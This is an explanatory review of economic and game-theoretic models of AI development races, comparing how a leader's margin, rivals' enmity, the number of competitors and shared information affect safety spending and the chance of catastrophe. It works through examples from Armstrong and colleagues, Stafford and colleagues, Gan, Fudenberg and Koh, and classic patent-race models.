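# Leaders, laggards and restraint in AI races

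## What a lead is, and what restraint asks of each side

An AI race is a competition between developers, or between the states behind them, to be first to build a very powerful AI system. Writers don't agree on a more exact definition, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no common one. In most versions, coming first brings a large advantage, and hurrying makes a disaster more likely. Slowing down therefore concerns everyone in the race, but it would require different things of those in front and those behind. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, American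 developers and officials feared that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Suppose developer B can do today what developer A could do six months ago, and both are asked to delay three months for extra safety testing. If only A agrees and B keeps progressing as A did, A's lead shrinks to three months. If only B agrees, it falls nine months behind. If both agree, the gap stays at six months, which suits A, but B may resent it if it had been catching up. At that pace, A can take a delay shorter than its lead and stay ahead, while any delay B takes alone puts it further behind.

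How much the delay improves safety also depends on who pauses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and assumes that the chance of disaster depends only on the most advanced system and how far it has run ahead of safety research. On that assumption, a pause by A reduces the danger, but if B pauses while A carries on, B loses three months and nobody is safer.

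### Measuring the lead

The leader is the developer or state with the most advanced capability at a given moment, and a laggard is a competitor that is behind but still in the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, China may trail the United States without being a laggard in that race.

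The lead, or gap, is the distance between the two sides, and it has more than one measure. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two rival countries, separates the gap in capability from the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. Both differ from the catch-up time: the number of months for which the leader could stop dead and still be in front. The difference arises because a follower advances partly by its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already found out. Gan assumes that this borrowing, or diffusion, closes a fixed share of the gap each month. It is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower draws near, until only the follower's own, slower research is left. With constant speeds the catch-up time is

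T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops.

In Gan's example, B is six months behind A and needs twelve months to catch up if A halts, which implies that about four fifths of B's progress comes from diffusion. By the formula, the three-month delay removes about two fifths of A's gap in capability but leaves nine months of catch-up time. If B instead has as much computing power as A and relies on its own research alone, it is still six months behind but reaches a halted A in 4.4 months, and the same delay leaves A about six weeks. "Six months ahead" is therefore a poor description of how secure a leader is. Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and offers the results as illustrations, so they are no guide to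 the real distance between any two countries.

In a close race, the lead is small enough that a modest change in effort or caution can decide who wins. At parity, the rivals have roughly equal overall capability.

### The price of caution

A lead matters for safety only if effort or time spent on safety lowers a competitor's chance of winning. This assumption is called the safety–performance tradeoff. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it very simply. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

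Suppose A has a capability of 0.9 and B has 0.7. If A chooses safety of 0.8 and B chooses 0.5, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.2. B wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A could have won only by cutting its safety below 0.7.

How far a team will go in that direction depends on what it loses if the other side gets there first. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity. They count a team's own safe success as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's safe success as 1 − e, where e is the enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins and has no reason to gamble. At e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as the disaster itself. (They leave out enmity above 1, where a team would actually prefer the disaster.)

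The tradeoff may not hold in practice, for instance where testing also improves the product. It also varies between models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only how fast to go and safety research advances at its own steady rate, so caution means going slower.

### Equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no side gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Once both are in one shop, neither gains by leaving for the other, not even the friend who dislikes the coffee, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium therefore need not be anyone's favourite outcome, and when there are several, the theory alone does not determine which one people will reach.

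A race can leave both sides worse off than if they had both paused. In Gan's worked example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival pauses and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if it races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 each. If the payoff for racing alone fell below 2.5, both pausing would become an equilibrium alongside both racing, and the problem would be whether each country trusted the other to pause.

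Economists often analyze races that unfold over time by looking for a Markov-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each side's choice depends only on the present state of the race and is the best it can make from every state that could arise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the state consists of each firm's capability and the level that safety research has reached. A firm may slow down because its rival is now far behind, but it may not speed up to punish a promise the rival broke last year unless the breach changed one of those three numbers.

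At intermediate levels of risk, their model has both a racing equilibrium, in which both firms permanently develop at full speed, and what they call a pacing equilibrium. Pacing means developing only as fast as safety advances. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up. Tied firms pause together unless they are already too far beyond the safety level. A firm that is behind always races.

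### Holding back alone and holding back by agreement

Restraint is any limit on the speed or scale of AI development, or on deployment. A developer that adopts it alone needs nobody's consent and can drop it at will, but doesn't bind anyone else. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of AI companies, makes this last point about both firms and countries. How long such restraint can last depends on the size of the lead. In Gan's example, a leader that pauses alone has to restart within twelve months or the follower overtakes it. A pause that both sides keep can last longer, but it needs terms, a way to check that they are being followed, and a reason for each side to sign.

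Roussel and colleagues build the difference into their model by giving each state two thresholds for how bad a loss of control over AI must look before the state will pause. The lower threshold applies if its rival pauses too, and the higher one applies if its rival keeps racing. A state whose estimate falls between the two will keep to a joint pause but will not pause alone.

Willingness to be cautious also differs from willingness to be bound. B may test its systems as carefully as A does and still refuse a treaty because it would stop B from ever catching up. Or B may be reckless and sign gladly because the terms restrict A more than B. B's decision depends largely on the kind of agreement offered. A freeze holds each side at its present level, which preserves the gap. An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for both, so the laggard can still catch up. A catch-up guarantee, such as a higher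 quota, a later deadline or shared technology, assures the laggard that it will not stay behind permanently. If B rejects a freeze, that is good evidence that it objects to staying second, but rather weak evidence that it takes the danger lightly.

### Three claims

Much of the argument over leaders and laggards comes down to these:

- A secure leader can afford safety, while a close race drives competitors to cut corners.
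- Laggards refuse limits that would fix them in second place.
- A wider lead calms the race.

Close races are commonly thought to make developers less careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicts that competing companies will invest less in responsible development, and that how much less depends partly on how close the race is. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry is already making companies cut corners. These claims readily suggest a policy of widening the lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one version, in which the United States and its allies get far enough ahead to have room for stabilising measures when progress is fastest.

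That policy works only if the leader uses the room its lead provides to be safer, not to get further ahead, and the laggard doesn't respond by taking larger risks. Widening the lead can also involve a period of faster racing, which must not reduce safety by more than the lead later improves it. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium shows that the leader can hold back while the follower does not. The leader pauses without any agreement, and the follower races until it catches up.

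A race can also become less risky without any change in the leader's behaviour. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, doesn't pursue a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Widening the lead could therefore keep such a laggard from taking that risk, however careless the leader was. The effect reverses when the rivals are highly hostile and similarly capable. In that case, the model's laggard is willing to cut corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

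The claim that laggards would refuse a freeze is about whether they would consent, not how careful they are. A careful laggard could still refuse, and a reckless one could agree if it liked the terms. A wider lead could make the leader more careful but also make an agreement harder to reach, because a freeze would hold the laggard at a greater disadvantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leader might keep its lead by agreement if it credibly promised to share power and benefits with the laggards afterwards, but concedes that making such a promise credible is very hard.

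### What the evidence can bear

A formal model can show that a claim follows from stated assumptions, and changing them one at a time can reveal which one the claim depends on, but the model cannot establish that the assumptions hold. For example, whether B's caution matters at all depends on where the modeller places the danger. Fudenberg and Koh put all of it at the frontier, whereas Gan treats the follower's programme as a separate source of catastrophe.

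Experiments let researchers observe behaviour instead of assuming it, though the stakes are small. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, and their findings about being ahead or behind come from exploratory analysis done afterwards. Players also reached those positions through their own earlier choices rather than by assignment, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The risk in this game fell on the player who took it, whereas the disaster in most of the models falls on everyone.

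Treaty history is the best evidence of what a trailing power will and will not sign, because it involves real governments and real stakes. But the cases are few, and signed treaties over-represent the bargains that laggards found acceptable. It is also uncertain whether this evidence applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

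Public statements are plentiful and easy to make. They show what a developer or government wants others to believe, which may not be its actual reason for supporting or opposing limits. A leader that calls for limits may fear the technology, or may see that limits would protect its position. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of the 2026 proposals warned that government intervention could mainly shelter incumbent firms and their profits. A laggard's objections to limits may likewise be sincere or self-interested.

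A developer's actions deserve more weight than its words because restraint requires giving something up. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer delayed a release because it was comfortably ahead, frightened by a test result, or short of computing power. They also have trouble telling who was ahead at the time, because companies hold capabilities internally before they deploy them. Even a well-documented pause by a leader doesn't show what that leader would have done with a rival one month behind.

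## Models in which a larger lead buys more safety

The best-known model of how a lead affects safety comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who issued it as a report in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. In their model, the leader's safety is directly proportional to its lead until the leader is completely safe.

### Two teams and a known gap

In the model described above, the team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins. A winner with safety s expects a payoff of s, and the loser expects (1 − e)s, where e is the loser's enmity. The loser's safety affects nobody because the loser never finishes its system.

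Take the earlier example, in which A has a capability of 0.9 and B 0.7. Both teams know these numbers, and Δ stands for A's lead of 0.2. Suppose A chooses safety s. If B concedes, it expects (1 − e)s. To win, B has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what it then expects to get. B therefore concedes as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e

A gains more from winning if its system is safer, so it raises its safety to this limit. Its safety is then the lead divided by the enmity, e, or 1 if the lead is at least e.

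If B thinks A's victory is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), A's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At e = 0.5, A's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. B then gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by conceding and slightly less than 0.2 by winning, so it has no reason to race. If A had chosen 0.6, B would get 0.3 by conceding but almost 0.4 by undercutting A, so it would race. A has no reason to change its safety level either. B's safety is 0.2, so both teams score 0.5 and A wins, assuming it wins ties. If A were any more careful, it would lose to B, whose system is safe only 20% of the time, and A's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

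Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same level of enmity, but this derivation uses only B's. A could care little about losing to B and still have to cut corners on safety because B is desperate not to lose.

The formula is best read as an upper limit on A's safety. When e is below 1, the game also has equilibria in which A is less safe. For example, B could set its safety at 0 without being worse off, since it loses anyway, and A would then have to go down to 0.2 to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues use the highest safety level A can choose without tempting B to overtake it.

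### More enmity, more teams, more information

Armstrong and colleagues average the danger over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on who takes more risks, and the teams take no precautions at all. The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

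| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Enmity has the same effect here as it did for A and B. The more a team minds losing, the more it gains by overtaking the leader, and the less safety the leader can maintain.

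Extra teams add danger in two ways. If all capabilities are known, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best team and the runner-up, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. With μ = 2, the gap is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. If teams know nothing about capabilities, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut harms the team only if it wins, which happens one time in five with five teams, so teams have less reason to be careful as the number of rivals grows.

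An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5, the formulas imply that a race with five teams is safer than one with two once μ exceeds about 3.8.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close, so it has little reason to cut safety. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all teams know one another's capabilities, even a very strong leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind, and close races are fairly common. Full information is therefore the most dangerous case on average, although at low μ and low enmity, knowing only one's own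 capability can be worse. Knowing the size of a lead still does no harm when the lead is wide.

### When a lead only improves the odds

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the smallest advantage wins the race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their model, a state with better performance is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on the decisiveness of the race. A preliminary draft of the paper, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formula:

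chance that A wins = exp(m·k_A) / [exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B)]

Here k is a side's performance, which is its capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness. At m = 0, each side is equally likely to win. If A's performance is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 88% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

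If two states learn that they are far apart in capability, both compete less and can be more careful, because cutting corners would hardly change who wins. If they learn that they are close, both reduce safety drastically, because a small cut could well decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore usually safer than private knowledge, which largely reverses the earlier warning about information. States that know only their own position never learn that one of them has no real chance of winning, so they keep taking risks. In one simulation in the 2022 draft, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above about 6.

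Which case fits AI depends on how progress happens. Emery and colleagues suggest that a race would be decisive if the winning system came from applying more computing power to known algorithms, because the competitor with more resources would then win quite reliably. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, small leads matter less because luck plays a larger part.

Decisiveness also changes how much a lead improves safety. Solving the draft's equations for two sides at m = 5 and e = 1 gives the figures below. The last column shows the chance of disaster when the best score always wins.

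| A's lead | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster | If the best score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 58% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 47% | 50% |

A still becomes more careful as its lead grows, but a tie is much less dangerous than before, so a lead has less risk to reduce. B also becomes less careful as it falls behind, and at a lead of 0.2 it still wins 42% of the time. The first 0.2 of lead therefore lowers the chance of disaster by only two percentage points. These figures are for one setting of the model, but they show that the leader can become safer without making the race much safer.

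Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the losing side's system can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's. According to their draft, this is partly because the loser tends to be the side that took fewer precautions. Each side also bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit, so it is tempted to rely on the other's.

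### Splitting an industry among more firms

The models so far take each team's capability as given. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In the model, when the same total stock is spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry as a whole goes faster and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

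They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an announcement by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out still suffers from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

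The same critical number determines how extra resources affect the risk. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, they also use the extra resources to become safer, and the risk can fall, but when there are more, the risk rises. This supports a version of the first claim, that a comfortable developer can invest in safety. Comfort here comes from having few rivals and ample resources, so a firm with a long lead in a crowded field could still lack it.

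More competitors are not always worse. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, two competitors are the worst case. Each player decides how powerful, and therefore how risky, to make its version of a technology. If any version exceeds an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. If none does, a more powerful version has a better chance of winning. The most dangerous version sets the risk for everyone, so a player who is more careful than the others gains no safety from its caution. It therefore loosens its restrictions until it has caught up, and all players end up equally reckless. How reckless they can be depends only on the player who cares most about winning.

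Adding players to a two-player race makes it less likely that a small increase in power will change who wins, so the temptation to be reckless falls as long as the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only one team finishes and that only its safety matters, whereas Polborn assumes that everyone finishes and the worst product matters. Polborn's players differ in how much they want to win but not in capability, so the model has no leader in the sense used here. It still suggests that a cautious developer facing one determined rival may have no safe point at which to stop, particularly if a small advantage in power almost guarantees victory. In that case the model predicts minimal safety restrictions, even if every player values winning far less than it fears the catastrophe.

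### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

A lead can relieve only the pressure that comes from rivals, and developers may have other reasons to hurry. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three identical labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

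Three things push the labs to go faster, and only the last is a contest for first place. The labs prefer to get their profits sooner. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, since the other two labs bear the rest. Arriving earlier also improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

If Gan removes only the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33% with the contest still running, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The two shares differ because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger is also more easily tempted by the prize. Averaged over the two orders,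 removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

These percentages come from a scenario in which Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that half. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed second, and 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for other labs' losses are enough to explain racing at that pace without the contest.

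When the contest's strength is held fixed, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. This result matches that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues rather than Polborn's, although in Gan's model each new lab adds its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total.

In Gan's model, the labs are level and don't respond to one another's progress, so the paper has no direct result about leads. Its case without a contest gives a rough upper limit on how much a secure lead could improve safety. A leader certain to win the prize would no longer need to hurry for it, but would still ignore the harm its speed does to others. In Gan's main scenario, ignoring that harm is enough to leave the chance of catastrophe at about twice the level under the common rule.

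### One decision, one prize and the price of safety

Fudenberg and Koh point out that both the model of Armstrong and colleagues and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are static, because each firm decides only once. In the example with A and B, A spends its entire lead on safety, so the two teams finish with equal scores. If there were another round, A would begin it level with B, and the formula would give a safety level of zero. A leader that expects the race to continue therefore has a reason to save part of its lead, and may be less careful now than the formula predicts.

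A static model also fixes the lead from the start, whereas firms in a longer race can compete for it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals observe a firm's new capability only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, so it gains more by abandoning a slow pace that both firms had been keeping. The prospect of a large lead can therefore cause firms to race, even if having that lead would make the winner careful.

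The single prize is easier to relax. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model of Armstrong and colleagues: whoever wins donates a share τ of the prize to good causes. The losers then lose less, because they care about some of those causes too. If d measures how bad a firm thinks the donation is compared with a disaster, on the same scale as enmity, the pledge multiplies enmity by

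(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose A and B each pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, so that d = 0. Enmity of 1 then acts like enmity of 0.5, and A's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 with no change in its lead. In this model, halving enmity increases the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead does. If A and B value the causes less, at d = 0.4, A's safety rises to 0.32. The pledges must be credible, however, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to break its pledge.

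Coming second may also have advantages. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy AI too early when there is a benefit to being first, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. The more firms can learn by waiting, the weaker the case for assuming that only the first one benefits.

Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety costs one unit of performance. Suppose it costs p units instead. To overtake A, B then has to give up Δ/p of safety rather than Δ, and repeating the earlier steps gives

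A's safety = Δ / (p × e), up to 1

If each unit of safety uses up half as much of the lead, the same lead allows twice as much safety. The amount of lead used per unit could also vary with how much safety the leader adds. Emery and colleagues list a constant rate among the restrictive assumptions of their model, along with the assumption that everyone knows what a given safety measure will achieve.

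Requiring labs to do more safety work doesn't necessarily end the pressure to race. In Gan's model, when every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety rather than 5%, the labs take computing power away from serving customers, both to meet the requirement and to raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

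How much a real lead helps also depends on how long it takes to make a system safe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 1 is by definition enough for complete safety, but nobody knows how many months that would be for an actual AI developer. If making a system fully safe took three months, a six-month lead would be ample even against the most hostile rival. If it took two years, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.25, and three races in four would end in disaster.

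## Models in which the trailing side is the danger

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. The laggard never finishes its system, so it affects safety only by threatening to overtake the leader. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets the laggard deploy its system too, so the laggard can be the main source of danger.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* is still a working paper. The November 2022 draft is labelled "Preliminary", and no later version seems to have appeared. In July 2026, the paper's page on the website of the research organisation GovAI still showed the 2022 abstract.

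### Deploy now or learn more

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, which goes to the first to deploy a new technology successfully. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state either deploys the technology or waits. At the end of the period, it has a fixed chance of rising one level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of failure or disaster.

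A state at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it can build, or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, which is weak and poorly understood. Before mastery, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly. The stronger version wins more often but is more likely to cause a disaster. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first. If the versions are equally strong, the order is random. The second state gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly.

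Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. The enmity, e, is on the same scale as before and is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues give an example in which the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each has a 25% chance of rising a level in each period. The weak version fails harmlessly half the time, and the strong version 5% of the time. When the leader deploys the weak version, the risk of disaster is 5%. They then vary the risk a state runs when it deploys the strongest version it can build.

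At an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their strongest versions immediately if that risk is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version.

The figures below come from solving the model for particular values. The last two columns show the chance that the race ever ends in disaster, first when one state starts ahead and then when both start at level 2.

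| Risk of strongest version | Enmity | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Total risk with a lead | Total risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.3 | Strong version | Deploys | 17% | 17% |
| 18% | 0.3 | Weak version | Waits | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 0.3 | Waits | Waits | 4% | 9% |
| 25% | 0.6 | Strong version | Deploys | 27% | 26% |
| 32% | 0.6 | Weak version | Waits | 11% | 34% |
| 40% | 0.6 | Weak version | Waits | 8% | 9% |

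In the first row, the leader takes a large risk because the laggard is about to deploy. It chooses the strong version because its expected loss is 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the weak one, which might let the laggard go first. If the leader knew that the laggard would wait, it would choose the weak version, because the loss would be 0.11 instead of 0.17.

The first two rows also show how safety research can backfire. Reducing the risk of the strongest version from 18% to 16% nearly doubles the total risk, because both states now find that version worth deploying. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation. Researchers would have to reduce the version's risk below about 9% before the race was as safe as it had been at 18%. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar pattern. In Gan's summary, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

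Doubling the enmity to 0.6 moves the two thresholds to about 31% and 34%. The leader also never stops deploying, though it switches to the weak version when the strongest version is very dangerous. If the strongest version carries a 25% risk, the higher enmity raises the total risk from 4% to 27%. More enmity never makes the race safer in this model, though it sometimes has no effect.

### When catching up makes the race safer

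In the table, a lead is usually safer than a tie. To see when this reverses, consider a laggard that expects a cost of v if it waits. Suppose its only version causes a disaster with probability d and fails harmlessly with probability f. Leaving aside what the leader does in the same period, deploying costs d + f × v. The laggard therefore gambles if

d / (1 − f) < v

If a laggard is almost sure to lose and hates losing enough, it will try to end the race even when a very high share of such attempts end in disaster.

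Stafford and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a second set of numbers. In this set, the strongest version a state can build carries an 11% risk of disaster, the leader's weak version carries a 1% risk, and each state has only a 1% chance per period of rising a level. If 14 in 100 of the laggard's attempts end the race, 11 in disaster and 3 in victory, the laggard deploys when its expected loss from waiting is more than 11/14, or about 0.79. At an enmity of 0.95, that loss is about 0.93, so it deploys.

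If the same laggard reaches level 2, it can build an equally powerful version with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. It also has an even chance in the rest of the race, so its expected loss falls to about 0.51 and it no longer needs the dangerous gamble. The total risk falls from 41% while it is behind to 7% once the states are level.

At an enmity of 0.5, waiting costs the laggard only about 0.52, so it holds back. A weaker laggard holds back even at 0.95. If only 11.5 attempts in 100 ended the race, 11 of them in disaster, the share would be 0.96, which is more than the cost of losing. The paper's general result therefore depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a weak version ends the race, e(1 − f):

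- If this product is at most twice the risk of the leader's weak version, both states wait for mastery and nobody causes a disaster.
- If it is larger but below a second threshold, a lead is safer than a tie.
- Above the second threshold, a tie is safer than a lead.

If two level states both wait for mastery, each has an expected loss of e/2, since each is equally likely to get there first. If one of them tries the weak version once, its expected loss is the risk of disaster plus f × e/2. Trying it is therefore better than waiting only if e(1 − f) is more than twice the risk, which is the first threshold.

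Stafford and colleagues prove the full pattern for cases where the weak version is safe enough when the leader deploys it, the risk of the strongest version is intermediate, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly. Their numerical checks suggest it holds more widely. How much a lead helps varies a lot. In the first example, a lead often halves the total risk, but in the second, at an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 6.7% with a lead and 6.8% at a tie.

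The result also holds under several changes to the model. A tie can still be safer than a lead when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, even though neither state then has a reason to deploy early just to stop the other's reckless attempt. If even level 3 is risky, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. With three states, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement at intermediate values.

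All these comparisons assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. Real rivals might not, particularly where each would hold back only if it expected the other to do the same. Knowledge also grows at a fixed rate in the model, so a laggard can't slow its research out of discouragement or speed it up out of fear.

### Followers who quit and followers who leap ahead

Economists have studied how a firm's position affects its effort in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery wins most of the reward. The classic models don't include a disaster that would harm all the firms, but they explain why some followers give up and others make a desperate effort to catch up.

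*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) starts with two firms, one of which began slightly earlier. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. Research is profitable for a single firm but not if both keep going. Since the leader always has more experience, it is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower foresees that it will have to quit by then, so it quits at once, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

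A follower competes if it has some chance of becoming the favourite, which is called leapfrogging. In one version of the model, research has two stages and a follower can get lucky in the first. In another, firms see each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can secretly speed up. Each firm can advance one step per period or pay more than double to advance two. A follower two or more steps behind quits, but one that is a single step behind sometimes pays to advance two.

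Suppose a patent is worth 10, one step costs 1, and a sprint of two steps costs 3. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 40% of the time and otherwise takes a single step, while the follower sprints 40% of the time and otherwise quits. If the follower sprints, it draws level only when the leader takes a single step, and then has an even chance of the patent. Its expected return from sprinting is therefore 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 0. The shorter the delay before firms see each other's progress, the smaller the gap at which a follower still competes, and with no delay any follower quits.

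This discouragement also appears in Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). The winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. The firm closer to the finish is not necessarily secure. Vickers's *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985) explains that whether a lead is large enough to make a rival give up also depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research.

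He and Harris also studied races in which one player mainly wants to stop the other from winning. That motive gives the player a strategic advantage because it makes the threat to keep competing more credible. High enmity may have a similar effect in an AI race, making a laggard harder to discourage than a firm that wants only profit.

Adding uncertainty makes the results less all-or-nothing. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. A related model in Vickers's thesis is a tug-of-war, in which a player wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. Once one player has a lead, both reduce their efforts sharply, but neither stops until someone has won.

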